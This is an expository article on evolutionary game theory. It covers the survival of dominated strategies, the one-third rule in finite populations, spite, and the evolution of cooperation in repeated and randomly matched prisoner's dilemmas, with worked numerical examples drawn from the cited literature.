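In Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations, the twin's share repeatedly reaches at least 10 per cent for *d* up to 0.31, and at least 1 per cent for *d* up to 0.66. These are large handicaps in a game whose payoffs are 1, 0 and −2. If players instead compare a strategy's payoff with the population average, the limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22. The general proof shows that small departures from the replicator equation can let dominated strategies survive, but it uses a game built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary games. In one simulation, the dominated twin survived even though players used the replicator's imitation rule nine times out of ten and tried strategies from the full list only the rest of the time.

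The twin survives here only if the strategies' shares keep changing. If the shares settled, payoffs would stop changing and players would abandon the twin. Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that under some forms of imitation, a strategy that always earns less than another can survive even when the shares settle. In one of their examples, a player makes up to *m* tries to find someone who uses a different strategy, then copies that person with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Users of a common strategy mostly meet each other and try again, so they find the rare strategy more often than its share would suggest. With two tries, a strategy that always earns four-fifths as much as its rival settles at a third of the population.

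Players in that example may switch to a worse strategy because they never compare it with their current one. When they do compare, the dominated strategy dies out in any game with two strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that it can still survive in larger games that cycle, if the way players choose whom to copy favours rare or common strategies.

### Small populations and the one-third rule

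The replicator equation treats the population as infinite. In a finite population, a type can take over by luck even if selection is against it, and a type that selection favours usually dies out while it is still rare. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) study a population of fixed size *N*. At each step, one member reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member picked at random. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over. If all members are equally fit, a single newcomer's type takes over with probability 1/*N*. Nowak and colleagues therefore say that selection favours A replacing B if a single A player in a population of B players has a greater than 1/*N* chance of its type taking over.

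Let *f*(*i*) be the fitness of A players when there are *i* of them, and *g*(*i*) the fitness of B players. The chance that a single A player's descendants take over is

1 / (1 + Σ Π *g*(*i*)/*f*(*i*)),

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1 and each product runs over *i* from 1 to *k*. The ratio for *i* = 1 appears in every product and the ratio for *i* = *N* − 1 in only one, so what happens while A is rare counts most. If the game has only a slight effect on fitness, the ratio at *i* has a weight of *N* − *i*. In a large population, the average share of A under these weights is one third. Since A's lead over B is a straight-line function of its share, selection favours A replacing B exactly when A would be ahead at a share of one third. This is the one-third rule.

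In the example game, A needs a population share above 0.6 to earn more than B, while B needs only 0.4 to earn more than A. Both thresholds are above one third, so selection favours neither type replacing the other in a large population. B's threshold would fall below one third if two B players earned more than 8 each instead of 6, with the other payoffs unchanged. Risk dominance requires only a threshold below one half, so B can be risk-dominant and still fail this stricter test.

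The exact condition for weak selection depends on *N*. By the formula of Nowak and colleagues, selection never favours A replacing B in the example game, and it favours B replacing A only in populations smaller than eight. In a population of ten where fitness is 0.99 plus one hundredth of the payoff, a lone A player takes over with probability 8.8 per cent and a lone B player with probability 9.9 per cent. Both are below the 10 per cent probability for a neutral newcomer. If fitness equalled payoff, a lone A player would earn 0 and leave no offspring.

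The one-third rule can mislead when the game has a larger effect on fitness. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives a coordination game in which one strategy needs a share of only two ninths to do better than the other. When fitness depends entirely on payoffs, selection favours that strategy replacing the other only in populations of 10 to 76. In larger populations, a single newcomer's descendants face too many steps at a disadvantage before they reach two ninths.

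### Spite

In a small population, a player can also get ahead by hurting others. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that an ESS player in a finite population acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs, and does so more strongly when the population is smaller.

The extreme case in the example game is a population of two A players. If one switches to B, its payoff drops from 8 to 4, but the other's drops to 0, so the switcher's type is fitter. In a population of *N*, a lone B player also loses 4, and its partner's loss of 8 lowers the average payoff of the other *N* − 1 players by 8/(*N* − 1). The switch raises relative fitness only if 8/(*N* − 1) is greater than 4, so *N* must be less than 3. With three players the two types tie, and with four or more the lone B player is less fit. In the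 ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model of this game, with spite becoming rarer as the population grows under strong selection.

Population size matters less if success depends on beating one's own partner. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a version of the replicator equation by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz in which a type's growth depends on its payoff minus its partner's. In the example game, two players who choose the same action tie, and a B player who meets an A player scores 4 more than that partner. B then spreads from any starting share, however small, so all A has no basin of attraction even in an infinite population. Even subtracting only half of the partner's payoff produces the same result.

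## When the same pair plays many rounds

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors take over because they always earn more than cooperators. If the same partners play repeatedly, a defector may lose more from its partner's later response than it gains at first. Members still meet at random, but a type is now a rule for playing all the rounds of a meeting, and each entry in the fitness table is the expected total payoff over those rounds.

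### Tit for tat against always defect

Suppose that in each round two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. After each round, the pair plays another with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *δ*), which is ten when *δ* = 0.9.

The players can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which round is the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round. Cooperating in the round before would then earn no reward, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in that one either. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains how the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

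A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players cooperate throughout and expect to earn 30 each. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine rounds expected to follow. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
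|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

If a share *x* of the population plays tit for tat, those players average 9 + 21*x* and defectors average 10 + 4*x*. Tit for tat is fitter once its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which the cooperative equilibrium has by far the larger basin of attraction.

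For other values of *δ*, a player who switches from tit for tat to defection when everyone else plays tit for tat loses (4*δ* − 2)/(1 − *δ*). A player who switches from defection to tit for tat when everyone else defects loses 1. The first loss is positive when *δ* is above 0.5, so cooperation is an equilibrium. It exceeds 1 when *δ* is above 0.6, which makes tit for tat risk-dominant in the two-strategy game. Tit for tat becomes the fitter type when its share of the population passes (1 − *δ*)/(3*δ* − 1), which falls to one third at *δ* = 2/3. By the one-third rule, selection in a large population therefore favours tit for tat replacing always defect when meetings last more than three rounds on average.

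The threshold of 0.5 is too low for tit for tat once other strategies are available. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit for tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth more than steady cooperation if *δ* is below 2/3. Between 0.5 and 2/3, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it requires a harsher rule, such as cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

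In the example game, all A is an equilibrium even without repetition, but repetition makes it much easier to reach. Compare players who always choose B with copiers, who start with A and then copy their partner's last move. At *δ* = 0.9, copiers earn 80 with each other and 54 against a B player, while B players earn 58 against a copier and 60 with each other. Copiers are fitter once they make up more than 3/14 of the population, or about 21 per cent, whereas A players in a one-round game need more than 60 per cent. The copier's rule is risk-dominant whenever *δ* is above 0.5, because a copier who meets a B player loses payoff only in the first round.

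### How reciprocators get a start

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton argued in 1981 that natural selection would carry a population from defection to reciprocity. Axelrod had earlier invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament with matches of 200 rounds, and tit for tat won. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, restates the evolutionary argument in terms of endless games in which only the long-run average payoff counts. A reciprocator's loss in the first round then has no effect on its average. With the payoffs above, a reciprocator averages 1 per round against a defector, the same as a defector gets against another defector, but 3 with another reciprocator. Reciprocators therefore spread however rare they are.

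With *δ* = 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 where defectors earn 10, so its type will probably die out. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that the first reciprocators might be relatives or live close together. If a share *p* of the reciprocators' meetings are with each other, they average 9 + 21*p*, while defectors, who hardly ever meet them, still average 10. Reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors when *p* is above 1/21. The argument depends on this small departure from random matching.

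Maskin also points out that always defect is unusually easy to displace for an uncooperative strategy. Alternators, for example, cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, but defect forever once either player breaks the pattern. At *δ* = 0.9, two alternators earn 20.5 each. In a population of alternators, a newcomer who defects from the start earns 14, and one who cooperates in an even round loses immediately and then faces permanent defection. A newcomer who keeps to the pattern also earns 20.5, so no newcomer does better than the alternators.

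### The folk theorem for repeated games

Alternation is one of an enormous number of equilibria. By the folk theorem for repeated games, which is unrelated to the one in evolutionary game theory, if *δ* is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can give the players any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than from mutual defection. In the proof, the players follow any sequence of moves that gives both of them more than 1 per round on average, and each threatens to defect forever if the other departs from it. A player who departs gains at most a few points once, but the loss continues for as long as the pair stays together.

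The threat can sustain quite poor outcomes at *δ* = 0.9. For example, the players could cooperate in the first round of every six and defect in the other five. In a cooperative round, a player who defects can expect 5 + 9 = 14 from then on, while one who keeps to the pattern can expect 14.3. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium, though it yields less than half of what steady cooperation does. Maskin calls the resulting theory "practically unfalsifiable", since almost any observed behaviour fits some equilibrium. Economists hoped that evolution would narrow the range of equilibria.

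### Why no pure strategy is fully stable

The ESS test rules out every strategy without random choices when *δ* is high enough for reciprocity to matter, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. A rule for repeated play has to specify what to do after every possible history, but most histories never occur when everyone uses the same rule. A newcomer whose rule differs only after histories that never occur behaves exactly like everyone else and earns as much. The two rules then tie on both conditions of the test, so the common one fails.

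In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators are newcomers of this kind. Nobody defects, so everyone earns 30, and the unconditional cooperators' share can drift up or down by chance. A defector earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit for tat. If unconditional cooperators have a share *c*, a rare defector therefore averages 14 + 36*c*, which exceeds 30 once *c* is above 4/9.

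Defectors who enter at that point don't necessarily take over, because they reduce the number of unconditional cooperators and are then left facing tit for tat. The replicator equation for these three types has an exact solution, in which defectors who start out very rare win only if *c* is above 8/9. If *c* starts at 60 per cent, defectors rise to about 21 per cent and then die out, leaving unconditional cooperators with 26 per cent. So a few defectors arriving early can protect cooperation by reducing the number of players who make it vulnerable.

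Newcomers can open the way for another strategy even if they are not victims of defectors. Boyd and Lorberbaum considered tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. When tit for tat meets suspicious tit for tat, they take turns defecting, and at *δ* = 0.9 the tit-for-tat player earns 23.7. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27 against the same opponent. It is therefore fitter than tit for tat if mutation keeps a few suspicious players in the population.

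Neutral stability is a weaker standard, which requires only that no rare newcomer does strictly better. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, infinitely many strategies meet it, and their levels of cooperation range from none to complete. Two well-known arguments are meant to show that selection still favours the efficient ones, where the players' combined payoff is as high as possible.

### Rare errors in play

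If players sometimes defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse, every history occurs occasionally, so rules that prescribe different moves after any history earn different amounts. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes remove the ties in payoff but don't favour cooperation. The strategy of always defecting meets the condition whenever *δ* is below 1, because cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 1 in any round and never changes what the defector does.

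Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, reached a stronger conclusion by also assuming that players are extremely patient. Their argument is easiest to follow for the alternators. Sooner or later a mistake breaks the pattern, and two alternators then defect forever. A newcomer could behave like an alternator until the break and then cooperate for one round as a signal. After that round, it would cooperate forever if its partner had also cooperated, and defect forever otherwise. Two newcomers would recover from a mistake and earn 3 per round, while alternators would keep earning 1.

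If we ignore further mistakes, the payoffs in this contest from the break onward are the same as in the table for tit for tat and always defect. Signaling to an alternator lowers a newcomer's payoff by 1, just as opening with cooperation does against a defector. At *δ* = 0.9, newcomers are fitter only if they make up more than 1/17 of the population. The share they need shrinks toward zero as *δ* approaches 1, so Fudenberg and Maskin's assumption of patience matters as much as the errors do.

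Bernergård (2010), in a seminar note on *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, sets out the other assumptions. The game never ends, and players care only about their long-run average payoffs. They see each other's actual moves but not the intended ones. Each strategy must have a finite description. Mistakes are so rare that players compare strategies first by their payoffs without mistakes, then break ties by payoffs after one mistake, then after two, and so on.

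Because the list is finite, some history leaves the players worse off than any other. If play after that history is inefficient, a newcomer can behave like everyone else until it occurs and then signal, as in the contest with alternators. A stable strategy must therefore be efficient even after the worst history. When only one pair of payoffs maximises the players' total, play must also reach that total from the start. The only outcome that does so is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma here, and both players choosing A in the example game.

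The conclusion can fail when there are several ways to divide the largest total. Maskin describes a game in which the best outcomes give the two players a total of 5, but a stable strategy gives each player only 2. A player who deviates receives 1 from then on, while the other receives 4. These payoffs already total 5, so newcomers can't gain by proposing something better after a deviation.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a stable cooperative strategy exists. Their example, known elsewhere as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates in the first round and then whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After a single mistake, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. This works for the payoffs Maskin uses, which are 3, 2, 0 and −1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects against it alternately earns 5 and 1,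 for a discounted total of 31.1 at *δ* = 0.9, more than the 30 from cooperating. Against a rule that defects for two rounds before returning to cooperation, that player would earn only 24.8.

### A small cost of complexity

The other argument replaces errors with a preference for simple rules. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) treats a strategy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after each possible move by the partner. A machine's complexity is its number of states, which is one for always defect and two for tit for tat.

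Binmore and Samuelson compare a common machine with a newcomer in three steps. The machine that earns more against the common one wins. If they tie, the one that earns more against the newcomer wins, and if they tie again, the one with fewer states wins. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's model, the game never ends and only average payoffs count. Binmore and Samuelson find that a stable machine must, after some opening moves, maximise the combined payoff when it plays a copy of itself.

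Tit for tat fails this test because it never uses its defecting state when everyone cooperates. An unconditional cooperator then has an advantage, since it earns the same payoff without that extra state. A stable machine has to use all its states when it meets a copy of itself. Binmore and Samuelson's example, tat for tit, defects in the first round against a copy of itself and cooperates afterwards. The first defection uses the punishing state and doesn't lower the long-run average payoff.

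If the common machine uses all its states, a more complex newcomer can also work out how to respond to it. The newcomer can open with a distinctive sequence of moves, cooperate if its partner plays the same sequence, and otherwise play a best response to the common machine. An inefficient population therefore can't keep such newcomers out.

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) reverses this conclusion by comparing complexity before payoffs against the newcomer, which makes always defect the only stable machine. Suppose each state reduces a player's fitness by a small amount *k*, and a share *ε* of tit-for-tat players enters a population of defectors. In an endless game, tit-for-tat players average 2*ε* more per round than defectors but lose *k* more for their extra state, so they are fitter only if *ε* is greater than *k*/2. Binmore and Samuelson's order corresponds to the case where *k* is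 negligible compared with *ε*, and Volij's to the reverse.

Volij's order follows from applying the standard ESS test to payoffs that include complexity. Under Binmore and Samuelson's order, a machine can pass without being a Nash equilibrium strategy, since a simpler machine may earn just as much against it. But this doesn't settle which order describes a real population, where the penalty for complexity and the number of newcomers both have a definite size.

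In *In and out of Equilibrium II*, Van Veelen and García (2012) simulated play with different costs per machine state. In endless games, cooperation almost disappeared when each state cost 0.1. As the cost fell toward zero, cooperation rose, but only to the partial level found with no cost. When the cost is close to zero, removing an unused state saves very little, so machines with unused punishments survive. Some of these machines are inefficient, and a newcomer who experiments to find out how they work may set off permanent defection. Binmore and Samuelson's test excludes such machines, however small the cost.

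### Populations that keep moving

Both arguments are meant to identify a strategy that a population will keep. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that without errors or complexity costs, no such strategy exists if *δ* is high enough and individual and common interests conflict in the one-shot game. For every equilibrium, some neutral newcomer can drift in and give an advantage to another type that could not have entered alone. They call this an indirect invasion. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat, which then allows defectors to invade.

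Indirect invasions also lead out of defection. In a population of defectors, suspicious tit for tat defects every round and earns the same 10 as everyone else. A player who cooperates twice before copying the partner's moves earns only 8.1 against a defector but 27 against suspicious tit for tat, which copies the early cooperation. This player earns more on average than the others once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population.

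A neutral type is as likely to grow as to shrink, so a type that starts with one member has a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 members. In a population of 1,000, a single suspicious tit-for-tat player therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of opening this route out of defection. A single unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players has about a 0.2 per cent chance of its type reaching 4/9 of the population, the share at which defectors begin to gain. These are two of many routes, and how often a population takes each one also depends on how often mutation produces the required types.

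García and van Veelen's 2018 simulations put no upper limit on the number of states a machine could have. Mutation could add or delete a state, change its move or redirect a transition. Populations of 512 and 1,024 started with defectors, played with *δ* = 0.75, and had a mutation probability of one in 10,000. Both populations moved repeatedly between high and low cooperation. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies won't end the cycle, and that how mutation generates new strategies matters more for the average level of cooperation.

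In the example game, indirect invasion favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it leads both into and out of cooperation. The difference arises because 8 is the highest payoff in the example game's table. If all members play A with each other in every round, they each earn 80 at *δ* = 0.9, and no newcomer can earn more against any of them, whatever rules they are following. Neutral drift therefore can't help B to invade. It can help A to invade a population that always plays B, because suspicious copiers, who start with B and then copy, earn the same 60 there as everyone else and can become common by chance. A newcomer who plays A twice before copying earns 72 against suspicious copiers and 48.6 against players who always choose B, so this strategy spreads once suspicious copiers reach 49 per cent of the population.

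### Which strategies last under errors and mutation

Errors are especially damaging to tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in reply, and they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. In an endless game with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so they average 2.25 per round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. An unconditional cooperator does not retaliate and averages almost 3 against tit for tat. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators, which could only drift in when there were no errors.

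*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds a similarly sharp effect among all deterministic rules that respond only to the partner's last move. Repetition strongly favours cooperation when there are no errors, but this advantage disappears as soon as any error is possible. Deterministic rules that also respond to the player's own last move keep the advantage when errors are rare but lose it when they are frequent. A higher continuation probability generally helps cooperation.

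In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) finds that cooperation can last almost indefinitely when mutation is common. The simulated games are endless, and every move has at least a one in 10,000 chance of differing from what a deterministic rule would prescribe. Players compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and are more likely to copy that member if its payoff is higher. The main experiment used populations of 1,000, a mutation rate of 1 per cent and strategies that respond to the last two rounds. Average payoffs approached the maximum in all 289 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Where steady cooperation was best, the prevailing strategies cooperated after mutual cooperation and could recover from mistakes.

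Nowak examined prisoner's dilemmas in which the helper loses 95 per cent of what the other player gains. Under strong selection, a population of 1,000 spent nearly all its time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5 and 5 per cent. At rates below 0.01 per cent, it spent more time defecting than cooperating, because mutation took a long time to produce the reciprocators who could end a period of defection.

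Cooperation usually collapsed because reciprocators drifted toward forgiving everything, as in the indirect invasion of tit for tat. Frequent mutation slowed this drift in large populations by maintaining a variety of strategies, but in populations of 100 it made cooperation collapse sooner. When mutation was rare in populations of that size, many stag hunts still reached the maximum payoff, while many prisoner's dilemmas remained at low payoffs. This fits the calculation for the example game, in which drift moves a population out of all B but not out of all A.

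These results are compatible with García and van Veelen's cycles, because every equilibrium may have a path out that the population does not often take. Their population of 1,024 produced about one mutant every ten generations, while Nowak's population of 1,000 produced about ten in each generation. The models also differ in the strategies they allow, and Nowak draws mutants disproportionately from rules that almost always or almost never cooperate after a given history. When mutants came evenly from all possible probabilities of cooperating, few games reached the maximum.

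Population size can have the opposite effect when complexity lowers payoffs. With *δ* = 0.85 and a fixed payoff reduction of 0.01 per state, van Veelen and García found less cooperation in larger populations. The rules that lead out of defection need extra states, so they are slightly less fit than always defect while they are rare, and chance is less likely to overcome even a small disadvantage in a larger population.

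## When partners change every round

When a pair stays together, a player can punish a partner's defection in the next round. Suppose instead that the members of a large population change partners every round and can't identify the people they meet, again with continuation probability *δ*. A tit-for-tat player now copies the last partner's move when meeting the next one, so the punishment falls on a different player. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this rule never does better than always defecting, because both types face the same mix of partners in every round and defecting earns more against any of them.

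In the example game, copying strangers is worse than not reacting at all. Take copiers, who start with A and then repeat their last partner's choice, in a population where everyone else always plays B. If copiers have a share *x*, a proportion *x*^*t* of them still play A after *t* rounds, because each B player they meet turns one of them to B. Their lead over B players is

10*x*/(1 − *δx*²) − 6/(1 − *δx*).

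At *δ* = 0.9, this is positive only when copiers make up more than about 88 per cent of the population. The threshold is 60 per cent for players who always choose A, and only 21 per cent for copiers with a lasting partner.

### The contagion strategy

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that cooperation among strangers can still be an equilibrium when each player knows only their own experience. Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates until they meet a defection and defects against everyone from then on. The population must be finite, so that defection eventually spreads back to the player who started it.

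If one of four players defects, the defector and their partner are both infected at the start of the next round. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and the infection doesn't spread that round. Otherwise each meets one of the two remaining cooperators, and everyone defects from then on. Cooperation ends after 2.5 rounds on average, counting the round of the first defection, and there is a 96 per cent chance that it ends within four.

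We can tell whether this deters a first defection by counting the cooperators the defector can expect to meet. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) does this for a population of any size. With four players, the expected number is (3 + *δ*)/(3 − *δ*). The defector earns 1 in every round, plus 4 for each cooperator met. At *δ* = 0.9 that comes to 17.4, while steady cooperation earns 30. Cooperating is better whenever *δ* is above 0.69.

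Players in larger populations must be more patient because the contagion takes longer to get back to the player who started it. The number of infected players can at most double each round, so it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a population of 1,000. If the contagion spreads at its average rate, the threshold for *δ* in that population is about 0.93, which corresponds to an average of only about 14 rounds of play.

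### Players must want to punish

The threat to defect works only if players will carry it out. A player who has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating, since defecting against new partners would lead them to defect too and make cooperation collapse sooner.

Suppose that in the four-player group, the first victim considers cooperating for one more round. With probability 1/3, the victim meets the original defector again and earns 0 instead of 1. With probability 2/3, the victim meets a cooperator, earns 3 instead of 5, and leaves that partner uninfected. That partner is then the only cooperator left, and the victim has a 1/3 chance of meeting them in the next round and exploiting them for an extra 4. This future gain is worth at most 4/3, which is less than the 2 lost by cooperating, so the victim punishes.

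The answer changes if defecting is less tempting, for example if a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3.2 instead of 5 and the cooperator earns 0.8 instead of 0. At *δ* = 0.9, a victim who spares a cooperator then loses 0.2 now and gains 0.66 later. Allowing for the chance of meeting the defector again, the victim gains 0.24 on average by cooperating. Following the contagion strategy is therefore against players' interest once a defection has occurred, so the strategy is not a sequential equilibrium, which requires players to act in their own interest after every history.

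Kandori solved this by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a lot. In this game with four players, the loss must be at least 0.92. With 1,000 players it must be at least about 180, because the victim has only one chance in 999 of meeting the defector in the next round, and the loss has to be large enough to matter at those odds. Camera and Gioffré prove that a loss of *N* − 2 times the gain from mutual cooperation is always enough. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, calls the requirement implausible for large populations, though it matters only when the temptation to defect is small. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the victim in a population of 1,000 gains 2 by punishing and would gain at most about 1.7 by slowing the contagion instead.

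### A public signal that ends the punishment

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the punishment milder. Everyone sees the same random number each round, and if it is high enough, all players return to cooperation. Let *q* be the probability that a punishment continues for another round. A lower *q* weakens the deterrent, but it also makes players more willing to punish, because they gain less from slowing the spread of defection when the punishment is more likely to end anyway.

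In the four-player game with payoffs of 3.2 and 0.8, the threat deters a first defection if *δq* is above 0.21, and victims are willing to punish if *δq* is below 0.41. If *δ* = 0.9 and the signal continues the punishment one time in three, *δq* is 0.3, which meets both conditions.

Ellison proved that some *q* works in every prisoner's dilemma and for every population size if *δ* is high enough. He chose *q* so that a player is exactly indifferent about being the first to defect. Each additional defector does less damage than the one before, because some of the people they would infect would have been infected anyway. A victim therefore gains less by holding back than the first defector would have, and so prefers to punish.

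Players can do without the signal by treating the rounds as several separate games. With ten games, for example, rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on form another, and players punish a defection in round 1 only in rounds 11, 21 and so on. Each game then continues with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which lies between the two limits.

The signal also makes cooperation much more robust to mistakes. If each of the four players defects by mistake once in 1,000 rounds, a mistake occurs about every 250 rounds. The first mistake permanently ends cooperation under the original contagion strategy, but with the signal it leads to only half a round of punishment on average. Without the signal, mistakes eventually end cooperation in each of the ten games, though Pei notes that average payoffs stay close to the cooperative level if mistakes are rare enough.

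### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

Punishing raises a victim's payoff in the current round of the prisoner's dilemma, but not in many other games. In Pei's example, sellers choose high or low effort and buyers choose whether to trust them. Both earn 1 when the seller chooses high effort and the buyer trusts. If the seller chooses low effort and the buyer trusts, the seller earns 2 and the buyer earns −1. A buyer who doesn't trust earns 0. After meeting one low-effort seller, a buyer will probably meet a high-effort seller next, so withholding trust would lower the buyer's expected payoff and spread the contagion.

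Deb and González-Díaz (2010), in *Community Enforcement beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solve this by delaying the punishment. In a long first phase, sellers work hard and buyers trust them. In a second phase, sellers shirk while buyers still trust them, and after that both sides cooperate indefinitely. A buyer who meets a shirking seller in the first phase keeps trusting sellers until the second phase, then stops. By then the buyer believes that the shirking began in the first round and has spread widely, so one more distrustful buyer would make little difference, and trusting a shirking seller would lose money. This works if the population is large enough and the players are patient enough.

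Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* that the folk theorem extends from fixed pairs to strangers in nearly all games, even without records, communication or a public signal. Changing partners therefore does little to narrow the range of equilibria.

### One committed defector

These results assume that all players follow the equilibrium strategy unless departing from it would raise their payoff. Ellison warned that contagion would not support cooperation if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. In a population of 1,000, such a player would bring everyone's payoff down to 1 within about a dozen rounds. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, add that players who suspect there is a defector somewhere will assume that the contagion has started, even if all their own partners have cooperated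 so far, so they have no reason to cooperate in the first place.

The contagion type also does badly on relative fitness. In a group of one committed defector and three contagion players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and *δ* = 0.9, the defector earns 17.4 and the others average 12.1. The defector would have earned 30 by cooperating, which is why contagion is an equilibrium. But if the members of this group compete only with one another, the defector's type spreads, because the punishment hurts the other three more than the defector. Schaffer's players in small populations gain from spite for the same reason.

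Contagion types can last if the population is split into many groups. Suppose a large population forms random groups of four, each group plays separately, and types then grow according to their average payoff across all groups. Contagion players earn more on average than defectors once they make up 46.5 per cent of the population, whereas tit for tat in fixed pairs needs only 6 per cent. Unconditional cooperators can also drift in, as they do with tit for tat, and once these cooperators reach about 37 per cent, a rare defector earns more than everyone else.

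In a single large population, the problem isn't limited to contagion strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, assume that each player may be a committed defector and that nobody knows exactly how many there are. If a normal player secretly imitates a defector, the others see what they would have seen with one more defector in the population. When the population is large, that number of defectors is almost as likely as the true one, so the imitator escapes nearly all punishment. In equilibrium, defectors therefore can't earn much more than normal players. But they do earn more whenever normal players cooperate, so normal players must cooperate very rarely.

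This holds however patient the players are and whatever they can observe about past play, as long as they don't know whom they are facing when they act. But the population has to be very large. Suppose each player is a committed defector with probability 1 per cent, and payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, normal players in a population of 60,000 can then cooperate in at most about 10 per cent of rounds. In a population of 1,000 the limit is 76 per cent, which rules out very little. The result also depends on uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knows there are none, the folk theorem applies.

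### Knowing something about the partner

In Kandori's second result, each player has a label, such as a reputation or a licence. In a simple version, everyone starts with a good label and loses it by defecting against a partner whose label is good. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, which leaves their own labels good. A player who always defects soon earns only 1 per round, while the others go on earning 3 with each other. But someone has to update the labels and know whom each defection was against.

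Players who see only a partner's past actions can't tell a punishment from an unprovoked defection. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that this information can still support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. In his equilibrium, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and choose at random with probabilities that depend on the partner's record. Heller and Mohlin add a small share of committed players. Some players are then more likely to defect than others, so a partner's record helps predict what they will do now. If the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, players are no longer indifferent.

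What can replace Takahashi's equilibria depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. This makes partners with clean records the best ones to exploit, so players defect against them at least as often as against partners with bad records. A player who always defects is then treated no worse than others and earns more in each round. Heller and Mohlin prove that if players' choices depend only on the partner's record, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives in such games, however many past actions players see.

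Cooperation can survive if defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator. In Heller and Mohlin's example, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player sees two of the partner's past actions, drawn at random. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two. After seeing one, a sixth of the normal players defect and the rest cooperate.

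The share of one sixth balances the gain and loss from defecting after seeing one defection. If the few committed players choose at random, a partner with one visible defection is a committed player with probability 1/3 and will defect with probability 1/6. Defecting against this partner gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3. But the defection also goes on the player's record, where two later partners will see it on average. If a share *s* of them defect in response, and each of those defections costs the player 4, the expected loss is 8*s*, which equals the gain when *s* = 1/6.

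This equilibrium passes the fitness test because strict players earn more and become more common when there are too few of them, and earn less when there are too many. Heller and Mohlin also show that small groups of newcomers do worse than the existing types. The result requires players to see at least two of a partner's past actions. If they see only one, cooperation survives only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is smaller than the gain from mutual cooperation.

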